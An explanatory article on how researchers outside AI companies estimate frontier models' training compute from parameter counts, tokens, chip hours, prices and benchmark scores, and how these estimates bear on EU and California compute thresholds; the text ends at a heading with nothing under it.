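# Estimating a frontier AI model's training compute from outside the company that built it

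## What is training compute, and why would an outsider need to estimate it?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. The similar term FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or data centre. Large recent models have taken more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), but few developers publish the figure. Laws and proposed treaties now impose duties based on training compute, so researchers outside the companies try to estimate it from a model's size and performance, chip sales, satellite images, building permits and electricity use.

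### Where the operations go

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are usually parts of words. In training, the model predicts the next token, and software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. This takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so total compute rises with both the size of the model and the amount of text. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of the network. Their training compute depends on the number of active parameters, the ones used for each token.

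This first stage is called pre-training. Post-training then turns the text predictor into a useful assistant. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, wrote in a 2025 essay with policy staff from Google DeepMind that pre-training took 90–99% of total training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. They estimated that the compute used in reinforcement learning for reasoning was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that pace, post-training would soon make up a significant share of the total.

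Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used as a yardstick, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, puts typical utilisation at 30–50%. At 40%, a single H100 would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 of them would need 29 days. Performing 10^26 operations in the same time would take 100,000 chips. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on roughly 17 trillion tokens takes 10^25 FLOP.

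A statement in the California Legislature's analysis of its AI bill describes companies at the 10^26 level as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. That is about right. Running 100,000 chips for 29 days uses 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, before salaries, data and failed attempts.

### Why laws count operations

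The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is at least as capable as the most advanced models, so its developer has extra duties on safety testing, incident reporting and security, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

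Proposals for stricter rules also set their thresholds in FLOP. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require declaration, approval and oversight for those above 10^22.

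The reasons for using training compute as the unit are mostly practical. A developer allocates compute, at least roughly, before training starts, so it knows in advance whether a rule will apply. An auditor can check the figure afterwards, and it means the same thing at different companies, which a test score may not. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes the modest claim that compute thresholds are one of the best available ways to pick out potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny.

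The link between training compute and capability has weakened, though. Epoch AI points to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which probably started from the older GPT-4o and added less than 10% to its compute, yet scored 77% instead of 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions. Part of that gain came from letting the model reason at greater length when it answers. Ruiloba Portilla examined how far such reasoning can replace training and found that models with less training needed much more of it. To reach 70% on the same test, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed about 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with around 10^25 needed 111,000. Training compute is therefore still a useful, if crude, way to sort models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its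 10^25 threshold, which dates from 2023, but that it had not committed to doing so.

### Why the developer's own figure may not be enough

Under the AI Act, developers count their own training compute and must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about, under the article reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, but it must first become aware of the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An independent estimate of training compute would help it decide where to use these powers.

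California's statute depends on a model's training compute, but the transparency reports it requires don't have to include that figure. They must list the model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem. It told the state's Department of Technology, which must review the statute's definitions every year from January 2027, to aim for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

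Outside estimates are even more necessary under a treaty. A regulator can demand documents from a company in its jurisdiction, but a government that suspects another government of hiding a training run can't do the same unless the treaty allows it. Under a ban like MIRI's, the hidden run would itself violate the treaty.

Public knowledge of training compute is also poor enough to justify outside estimates by itself. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, an explainer on SB 53, states that the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is several orders of magnitude above any current model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, a news item of December 2026, puts leading models at about 10^27. California enacted the law in September 2025, so the two statements are at most fourteen months apart. Growth of four- to fivefold a year would explain less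 than a factor of ten over that time, so at least one of the statements must be badly wrong.

### One name, several quantities

Some of the confusion comes from how people define "training." Two people with full access to a developer's records could report very different totals, depending on what they count.

The largest gap is between the compute used in the final run and the compute used in the research behind it. Before a company commits to a large run, it tests designs on smaller ones, and it abandons some runs midway. These earlier runs didn't shape the released model's parameters, but the model would be worse without them. A "new" model also often starts from the parameters of an old one, so counting only the latest run leaves out most of the compute that made it capable. Whether to count earlier models matters even more with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a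 large one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of its teacher's compute. Including the teacher's compute makes the total about 34 times larger.

Generating synthetic data, which is training text produced by other models, can also take significant compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, it came to about a quarter of the pre-training budget.

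Estimators also have to choose how to count operations in different number formats. Chips can work with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones, and an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. Training a given model on a given text takes the same number of operations in either format, but about half the chip time in 8-bit. Converting to "16-bit equivalents" therefore roughly halves the compute figure for a model trained in 8-bit. Conventions also differ for multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which Epoch AI counts as two FLOP and some papers report as one operation.

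An invented example shows how quickly training compute adds up. A developer takes last year's base model, which has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, and trains it on 4 trillion more. The developer also uses a model of the same size to generate 5 trillion tokens of practice material, then discards most of them. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, which is less than training takes. Reinforcement learning and a year of experiments account for the rest of the compute. Compute figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

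| Computation | Latest pre-training run only | All that fed into the model | All research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of the reused base model | – | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Further pre-training | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Synthetic data, including discarded text | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | – | – | 14.0 |
| **Total** | **2.4** | **13.6** | **27.6** |

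The first two totals differ by a factor of nearly six and fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold of 10^25, though nobody has lied. The third total matters because chips, buildings and power lines serve everything a company does, including experiments and customers' queries. An estimate that starts from them has to isolate the share used for a single model, while one that starts from the model's own size and data has to build up a total from those figures.

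### How the European Commission counts

The European Commission (2025) settled many of these choices in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, which are models that can perform a wide range of tasks. For the 10^25 threshold, developers should as a general rule include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to train a reused base model. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. The middle column in the example above follows the Commission's approach.

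The exclusions are just as important. Developers may leave out:

- exploratory research, and failed experiments with synthetic data
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- the training of a teacher model used in distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- operations repeated only to save memory.

Leaving out experiments makes the number easier to define, but it is harder to defend leaving out teacher models. A small, capable model's figure can then be far lower than the compute that produced its abilities. Epoch AI makes this criticism of compute rules in general.

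California counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. It also covers "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the AI Act's definition, as quoted in Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition*, refers only to floating-point numbers. It is unclear whether the European count would include a run in 8-bit integers. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. Epoch AI's database follows the same rule on precision and also includes reused base models, but it leaves out synthetic data and lists fine-tuning in a separate column, so its totals don't exactly match the Commission's measure.

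Developers may choose their method of calculation, and the annex describes two. The hardware-based formula is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation. One worked example has a language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The architecture-based formula, for ordinary language models in which every parameter works on every token, is C ≈ 6 × P × D, with P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

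Whichever method a developer picks, it should document its assumptions and give an estimate that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission says it will base enforcement on them. The margin is small compared with the sixfold gap in the example, but it still matters near the threshold. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24, and the upper part of that range is above the threshold.

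### Why errors come as factors

An error margin of 30% is a standard for people who hold the training logs. Outsiders' errors are much larger, and are better expressed as factors than as percentages. If an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could be up to three times too high or too low, the true value lies between 1 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25, which is 67% below the estimate or 200% above it. "Plus or minus 200%" would put the lower end below zero, while "within a factor of 3" describes both ends correctly.

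It also makes sense to state the uncertainty as a factor because both of the Commission's formulas are products, so an error in any one term multiplies the result. If an outsider knows the number of chips to within a factor of 1.5, the duration to within 1.5 and the utilisation to within 1.3, the worst case is an error of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.3, or about 2.9. Independent errors will seldom all be too high or all be too low, so the likely range is narrower. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, giving a factor of about 1.9.

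Epoch AI grades the training compute estimates in its database by precision, using ranges meant to contain the true value nine times out of ten. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31, or one and a half powers of ten. Its example of a speculative entry is OpenAI's GPT-4, whose hardware and training time it had to infer from secondhand reports. Even a "likely" estimate can be of little use to a regulator. If the estimate is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the range runs from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26, which includes both the European and Californian thresholds.

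## How is compute calculated from a model's size and its training data?

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, an outsider can calculate the pre-training compute with one multiplication. For a large language model the answer is usually good to within about ten per cent. The rule is

C = 6 × N × D,

where C is compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training. This is the European Commission's architecture-based formula, extended to mixtures of experts. Most leading developers keep N and D secret, though, so estimators have to guess them from prices, speeds and rival models, and the guesses are much less accurate than the rule.

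### Where the six comes from

Most of a language model's parameters are weights, each of which links one number going into a layer with one number coming out. To process a token, the computer multiplies each weight by its incoming number and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, so a forward pass, in which the model reads a token and predicts the next one, takes about 2 × N operations for a model with N parameters.

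The training software next calculates how much each weight contributed to the prediction's error. It works backwards from the last layer to the first and makes two calculations at each. One gives the effect on the error of a small change in each weight. The other gives the effect of a small change in each number entering the layer, which is used in the calculations for the layer before it. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4 × N operations per token and the whole cycle about 6 × N. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* leaves out the final step of changing the weights, because developers usually process a large batch of tokens before each change.

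Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, is a convenient test because Meta published both inputs. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI lists the same figure and grades it "high-precision". When it has enough information to count operations, Epoch AI prefers this method to calculating compute from chips and training time, which usually involves guessing the utilisation. Guesses within the typical range of 30–50% can change the answer by up to a factor of 1.7.

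### When the rule fails

The rule overestimates compute when a large share of a model's parameters are in its embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The computer looks these numbers up, which takes no arithmetic. In the original Transformer of 2017, the ancestor of today's language models, embeddings made up 62 million of 213 million parameters. Its developers trained it on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18. Leaving out the embeddings lowers the rule's estimate to 6.8 × 10^18. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the table is too small a share of the total to matter.

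Long contexts cause an error in the other direction, because the rule leaves out the arithmetic between tokens in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. In a standard design, this adds about 4 × L × W operations per token in each layer of a forward pass, where L is the number of tokens in the context and W is the width of the layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with a width of 16,384, so the total is 8.3 million × L operations per token. That is 8% of the 2 × N operations the rule allows for with a context of 8,192 tokens, and 134% with 131,072 tokens. Since attention relates each token only to earlier ones, the average is about half as much, or 4% and 67%. The rule therefore works well for training on short passages but poorly for training on whole books or code repositories.

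An outsider can't simply apply this correction to a closed model, because developers have found forms of attention that need less compute. A September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* measured how long models took to begin answering as prompts grew. The delay rose with the square of the prompt's length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, as expected with standard attention, but almost in proportion to length for Anthropic's Claude 5.

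D is the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats, so a text that the developer runs through training four times counts four times. If the whole dataset is run through four times, using its size as D gives a compute estimate that is too low by a factor of four.

The largest mistakes come from using a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters instead of its active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, as its name indicates. Putting the total into the rule makes the result 23 times too high. The same mistake with DeepSeek-V3, which activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, would make the result 18 times too high.

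### Guessing the number of active parameters

When a developer doesn't publish N, an estimator can start with the price of input tokens. Processing a prompt takes only a forward pass, or 2 × N operations per token, so the price puts a ceiling on N. Suppose a developer charges $1 per million input tokens and serves the model on H100s that cost $2 an hour and run at half their peak 8-bit speed. A dollar then pays for 1.8 × 10^18 operations, enough for a model with 900 billion active parameters to process the million tokens. But the developer presumably charges more than the chips cost. If chips account for half the price, the model has 450 billion active parameters, and if they account for a tenth, it has 90 billion. An estimator who doesn't know the markup can't do much better than the ceiling.

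Comparing prices over time is also risky. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models, which they attributed to economic forces, more efficient hardware and better algorithms. A model priced at a third of last year's may be smaller, or it may run on newer chips and sell at a thinner margin.

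Generation speed depends mainly on how fast the chips can read parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic for each new token. A server handles many users' requests at once, and together these use nearly all of a model's experts, so the chips read almost the whole model at every step. Speed is therefore a better guide to total parameters than to active ones. A server with eight H200s, a version of the H100 with faster memory, can read about 38 terabytes a second. If it generates 100 tokens a second for each user, it has ten milliseconds per token, enough to read about 380 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each.

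Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o from its price and speed. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens, compared with at most about 55 tokens a second and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil used a model of serving costs to work out how fast and how cheaply H200s could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. GPT-4o's speed and price suggested it was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters in total, though Erdil thought this could easily be off by a factor of 2. Such a small size was believable because the open models Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) already beat the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks.

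The same reasoning gives a much looser upper limit in 2026. Nvidia's newer racks link 72 chips, each of which reads about 8 terabytes a second. At 100 tokens a second, a rack can read nearly 6 trillion 8-bit parameters per token, 15 times as many as the eight-chip server. Software that produces several tokens each time it reads the memory raises the limit further. Speed is therefore weak evidence unless the estimator knows what hardware the developer uses.

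### Measuring size by what a model knows

Researchers have looked for methods that don't require knowing the markup or the hardware. In 2024, some recovered certain architectural details of closed models through public interfaces. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates parameter counts through more restricted interfaces, partly from the time a model takes to start its answer. In tests on 32 open models, the estimates came within 53% of the true count for those with more than three billion parameters. That would be an excellent result for a closed model, but the method depends on timing, and a company may serve its models differently from how the researchers served theirs.

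Another way to estimate a model's size is to test how many obscure facts it knows. A parameter can store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge, so a model that knows many obscure facts must be large. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models of known size on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from common knowledge to the founding years of little-known institutions and the specialities of rarely cited computer scientists. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. This relationship can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

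Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the range meant to contain the true size 90% of the time extended a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Some errors were much larger. The method estimated Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron at about 490 billion parameters, and Meta's 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout at 18 billion. Refusals seem to cause some of these errors, since a model that declines to answer a question gets the same score as one that can't answer it. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

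*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead estimates a model's size from how well it has memorized famous texts. *Hamlet* and the US Constitution appear many times in nearly every large model's training data, and larger models memorize them better. Nikolić had models predict the next word in passages from 37 such texts. For 19 open models that weren't mixtures of experts, every estimate came within a factor of 2 of the true size. For 16 mixtures of experts, the method gave only a lower bound, which ranged from 11% to 86% of the true total size. Nikolić assumed that developers weren't trying to hide anything, but a developer could make its model look smaller by training it to forget famous texts.

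For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion parameters, while Li's central estimate is 2.2 trillion, with a range of 0.7 to 6.9 trillion. If Nikolić's bound is again between 11% and 86% of the true size, the model has between 130 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The two results are therefore consistent if GPT-4.1 has 0.7 to 1 trillion parameters, near the bottom of Li's range. This overlap is narrower than either range alone, but it assumes that GPT-4.1 behaves like the open models in the tests.

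The larger drawback for estimating compute is that knowledge depends mostly on total parameters. Li confirmed this among open mixture-of-experts models, where the total parameter count predicted scores considerably better than the active count did. To get N, an estimator still has to guess what share of the parameters is active. Among the models Nikolić tested whose names include both numbers, that share ranges from about one in 6 for Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B to one in 27 for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *My picture of the present in AI* put the share at roughly one in 8 for GPT-4 and one in 20 to 30 for more recent open models. A closed model from 2025 or 2026 could be at either end of that range.

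### Guessing the number of tokens

Estimators can infer little about how long a model trained from its price and speed, which depend on its size. For D, they therefore look at models from the same period whose developers disclosed more. Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens are a natural reference point for 2024. For 2025, they can use Llama 4 Behemoth, a Meta model with 288 billion active parameters. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while it was still in training, which implies 30 trillion tokens.

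It used to be possible to infer D from N. In 2022 DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that training on about 20 tokens per parameter produced the best model for a fixed compute budget, so developers had good reason to stay near that ratio. Erdil explains that they moved away from it once serving customers became a large part of their costs, because a small model trained on more data is cheaper to serve than a large one trained on less. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained on 39 tokens per parameter.

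OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model released in 2025, was trained on far more tokens per parameter than Llama. It has 5.1 billion active parameters and took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. Assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, that is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train on 98 trillion tokens, or about 19,000 per active parameter. The token estimate would double if OpenAI trained in 8-bit, and would fall if some of the hours were used for reinforcement learning. In either case, no fixed ratio of tokens to parameters fits both this model and Llama, and a token count based on a rival's model could be several times too low.

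### Taking the GPT-5 estimate apart

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without disclosing its size or its training data. Epoch AI estimated that the model had about 100 billion active parameters and was trained on at least 30 trillion tokens. It estimated the pre-training compute at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the total training compute at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

With 100 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the rule gives 1.8 × 10^25, not 3 × 10^25. Reaching 3 × 10^25 with the same number of parameters would take 50 trillion tokens, which is consistent with "at least 30" but is a further guess. Post-training accounts for the remaining 2 × 10^25.

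Outside evidence on size fits the estimate but only weakly supports it. Li estimated that GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, has 2 trillion total parameters, with a range of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. The commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* noticed that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had discussed a "GPT-MoE" of 2 trillion parameters at a 2026 conference, with context lengths that matched GPT-5's. If the total is 2 trillion, 100 billion active parameters means that one in 20 is active. The active count would be 250 billion at one in 8, the ratio the commenter gave for GPT-4, and 67 billion at one in 30.

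The table below shows how total training compute changes when one input changes and the others stay at 100 billion active parameters, 50 trillion tokens and 2 × 10^25 FLOP of post-training. Post-training compute also rises and falls with the number of active parameters, because each token takes more compute to process in a larger model. The range for post-training is an assumption. It runs from a small addition, like the one OpenAI probably made for o1, to twice the pre-training compute.

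| Input varied | Range | Total compute, 10^25 FLOP | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 67–250 billion | 3.3–12.5 | 3.8 |
| Post-training compute | 10–200% of pre-training | 3.3–9.0 | 2.7 |
| Pre-training tokens | 30–100 trillion | 3.8–8.0 | 2.1 |

The number of active parameters is the largest source of error, even with the total fixed at 2 trillion. If each range has a nine in ten chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the combined error factor is about 2.8. Allowing for Li's uncertainty about the total raises it to 4.7. The midpoint of these ranges gives 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat above Epoch AI's figure, and applying the factor of 4.7 gives a range from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^26. GPT-5 is above the European threshold across that whole range, but it could be above or below California's.

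The errors in the parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D) probably aren't independent, which helps a little. A developer with a given budget can train a smaller model on more data. So if an estimator's N is too high, a D borrowed from other models is more likely to be too low. The two errors then partly cancel, and the product of N and D can be closer to the truth than either input.

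Comparisons between models are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute than GPT-5. Yet Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only 1.3 times the GPT-5 estimate, and that difference is well within the error. The article's illustrative pre-training budget for GPT-4.5, around $200 million, implies a wider gap, since it would buy 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at two dollars per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. The ranking may well be right, but it depends on which figure for GPT-4.5 one accepts.

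### Why reinforcement learning makes the method weaker

An estimator could safely ignore other training compute as long as pre-training made up nearly all of a model's total. That changed around September 2024, according to Epoch AI, when developers found ways to train reasoning models with much more reinforcement learning. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model made with them using $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs as well as one made without them using $200 million and $2 million.

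In reinforcement learning, the model first writes an attempt at a task, which takes 2 × N operations per token. Training on the attempt takes another 6 × N per token. At 100 billion active parameters, the 2 × 10^25 FLOP of post-training in the GPT-5 estimate would be enough for the model to write and train on 25 trillion tokens.

An outsider has nothing to check the 25 trillion figure against. The supply of pre-training text is limited, so rivals' datasets are some guide to how much a developer used. But in reinforcement learning the model produces its own text, and the developer decides how much. A million tasks with 100 attempts each, at 20,000 tokens an attempt, come to 2 trillion tokens. If the attempts are five times longer, the total is 10 trillion, even with the same model size and tasks. The compute per token varies too. A developer that discards three-quarters of the attempts before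 training uses 3.5 × N operations per generated token instead of 8 × N. Using models to score the attempts adds more operations.

Extrapolating from past growth doesn't solve the problem. If reinforcement learning added up to 10% to the compute behind o1 in September 2024 and then grew tenfold every four months, it could have reached more than 50 times the original pre-training compute by the time GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI doubted that such growth could last much more than a year. It must have slowed at some point, but outsiders don't know when, or whether it slowed at every company. A generous allowance for reinforcement learning may also be too high, because Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

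The rule accounts for nearly all of the training compute of a model like Llama 3.1 405B. If a reasoning model's post-training took twice as much compute as its pre-training, the rule would account for only a third of the total, even with exact values of N and D.

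## Can compute be inferred from how well a model performs?

Compute can be inferred only roughly from performance. Developers that publish nothing about size, data or chips still release test scores. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so an estimator can work backwards from a score to the compute that comparable models needed. For models from 2023 and 2024, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 5. This method has become less reliable since, because reinforcement learning can raise scores a great deal without a matching rise in compute.

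### From compute to score and back

The method rests on scaling laws. Researchers found these by training similar models of many sizes and measuring each one's loss, a number that is lower the better the model predicts text. Loss falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the loss that training can remove at all. DeepMind's Chinchilla study wrote this as

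L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where L is the loss, E the part of it that no amount of training removes, and N and D are parameters and tokens as before. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Benchmark scores follow compute less neatly. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, they usually trace an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. It is flat while the test is too hard for the models, steep in the middle, and flat again once they answer nearly everything correctly.

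Epoch AI uses these curves to estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores when it knows too little about the model's architecture or hardware. It takes models whose compute it knows, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron 4, and collects their scores on many benchmarks, including MMLU for general knowledge and BigCodeBench for programming. For each benchmark, it fits a sigmoid of score against compute, then finds the new model's score on the curve and reads off the compute. To check the estimates, it leaves out some of the scores and sees whether the results stay reasonable. Finally, it factors in anything it knows about the developer's chips.

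Epoch AI also advises fitting the curves only to models that turn compute into performance about as well as the new one does. For the leading models of 2024, it used models about as efficient as Llama 3 or better. This is sensible, but nobody can measure a model's efficiency without knowing its compute, so choosing the reference models already involves guessing the new model's compute. Epoch AI also warns against using the resulting estimates to study how scores depend on compute, since they would confirm the curve they came from.

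### How scatter in scores becomes an error in compute

In its steep middle part the curve is close to a straight line,

S = a + b × log₁₀ C,

with S the score and b the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase in compute. Solving for compute gives log₁₀ C = (S − a) / b. If models with the same compute differ in score by a typical amount σ, the error in log₁₀ C is therefore σ / b.

Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rise about 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute above 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. With a standard deviation of 6 points around that trend, a compute estimate based on a score has a standard deviation of 6 / 12 = 0.5 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. About a third of estimates would be off by more than that. Covering nine cases in ten, as Epoch AI's precision grades do, requires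 a factor of 6.6.

A scatter of six points is realistic. Five models in Epoch AI's results were trained with 8 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP and scored between 33% and 45%. The standard deviation of their scores is about 6.5 points after correcting for the slope. Compute estimates for individual models can be much further off. Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A line of the same slope through that point gives an estimate of 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which scored 42%. That is nearly seven times its actual compute. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 33%, the same line gives 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventeenth of Epoch AI's estimate from reports about its hardware. A curve fitted to all the models would divide the errors differently, but no rising curve can fit both models, because DeepSeek-V2 scored nine points higher than GPT-4 with a twentieth of the compute.

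### What happens when models run out of questions to get wrong

On a sigmoid from 0% to 100%, the slope at a score s is proportional to s × (1 − s), so it shrinks quickly near the top. The table below assumes a slope of 12 points at the midpoint and a test of 200 questions. It accounts only for chance in which questions are on the test, not for any real differences between developers.

| Score | Points gained per tenfold compute | Chance error in the score, points | Error factor for compute |
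|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 95% | 2.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 11 |

For a model scoring 98%, two more correct answers would raise the compute estimate about elevenfold. Mistakes in the answer key make the estimate even less reliable because they can lower the highest achievable score below 100%. A model that has reached that score could have used any amount of compute beyond what was needed to reach it.

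Saturation is common enough that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to combine scores from different benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Harder benchmarks can then distinguish models that score near the maximum on easier ones, and models that never took the same test can be compared. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach. It solves the saturation problem, but it only improves the measure of capability. The researchers deliberately assumed nothing about compute, so anyone estimating compute still has to fit index scores to models whose compute is known, and the scatter between developers remains.

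### How much of a score compute explains

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of that scatter. It compares the compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, calculated with the 6 × N × D rule, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A regression then divides the differences in score among compute, release period, developer and an unexplained remainder.

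Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in performance, and the regression leaves nearly half unexplained. At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences to compute. They got the second figure by using the regression to split the scores of the best early model, Llama 2 70B, and the best late one, GPT-4.5, into the parts attributable to each cause. The large share for compute means that these models got most of their ability from scale, not that one could infer their compute from their scores to within 10 or 20%.

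The spread in efficiency is more useful to an estimator. The most efficient developers needed up to 61 times less compute than small developers to reach the same score. Even among models from one developer, after correcting for release period, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If that distribution is symmetric, four in five models lie within a factor of 6.4 of their developer's typical efficiency. An estimator who knew that typical efficiency exactly would still face an error of that size.

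The frontier result also depends on shaky inputs. For large closed models, the study took estimates of N and D from the website LifeArchitect.ai. These put GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 60 times the figure on Epoch AI's list. Compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 by the first figure, but only about 80-fold by the second. GPT-4.5 also appears oddly inefficient for an OpenAI model in the regression, as it would if its compute estimate were too high. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these estimates and still found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier, but this version leaves out the large closed models that outsiders most want to know about.

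### Does the curve stay put?

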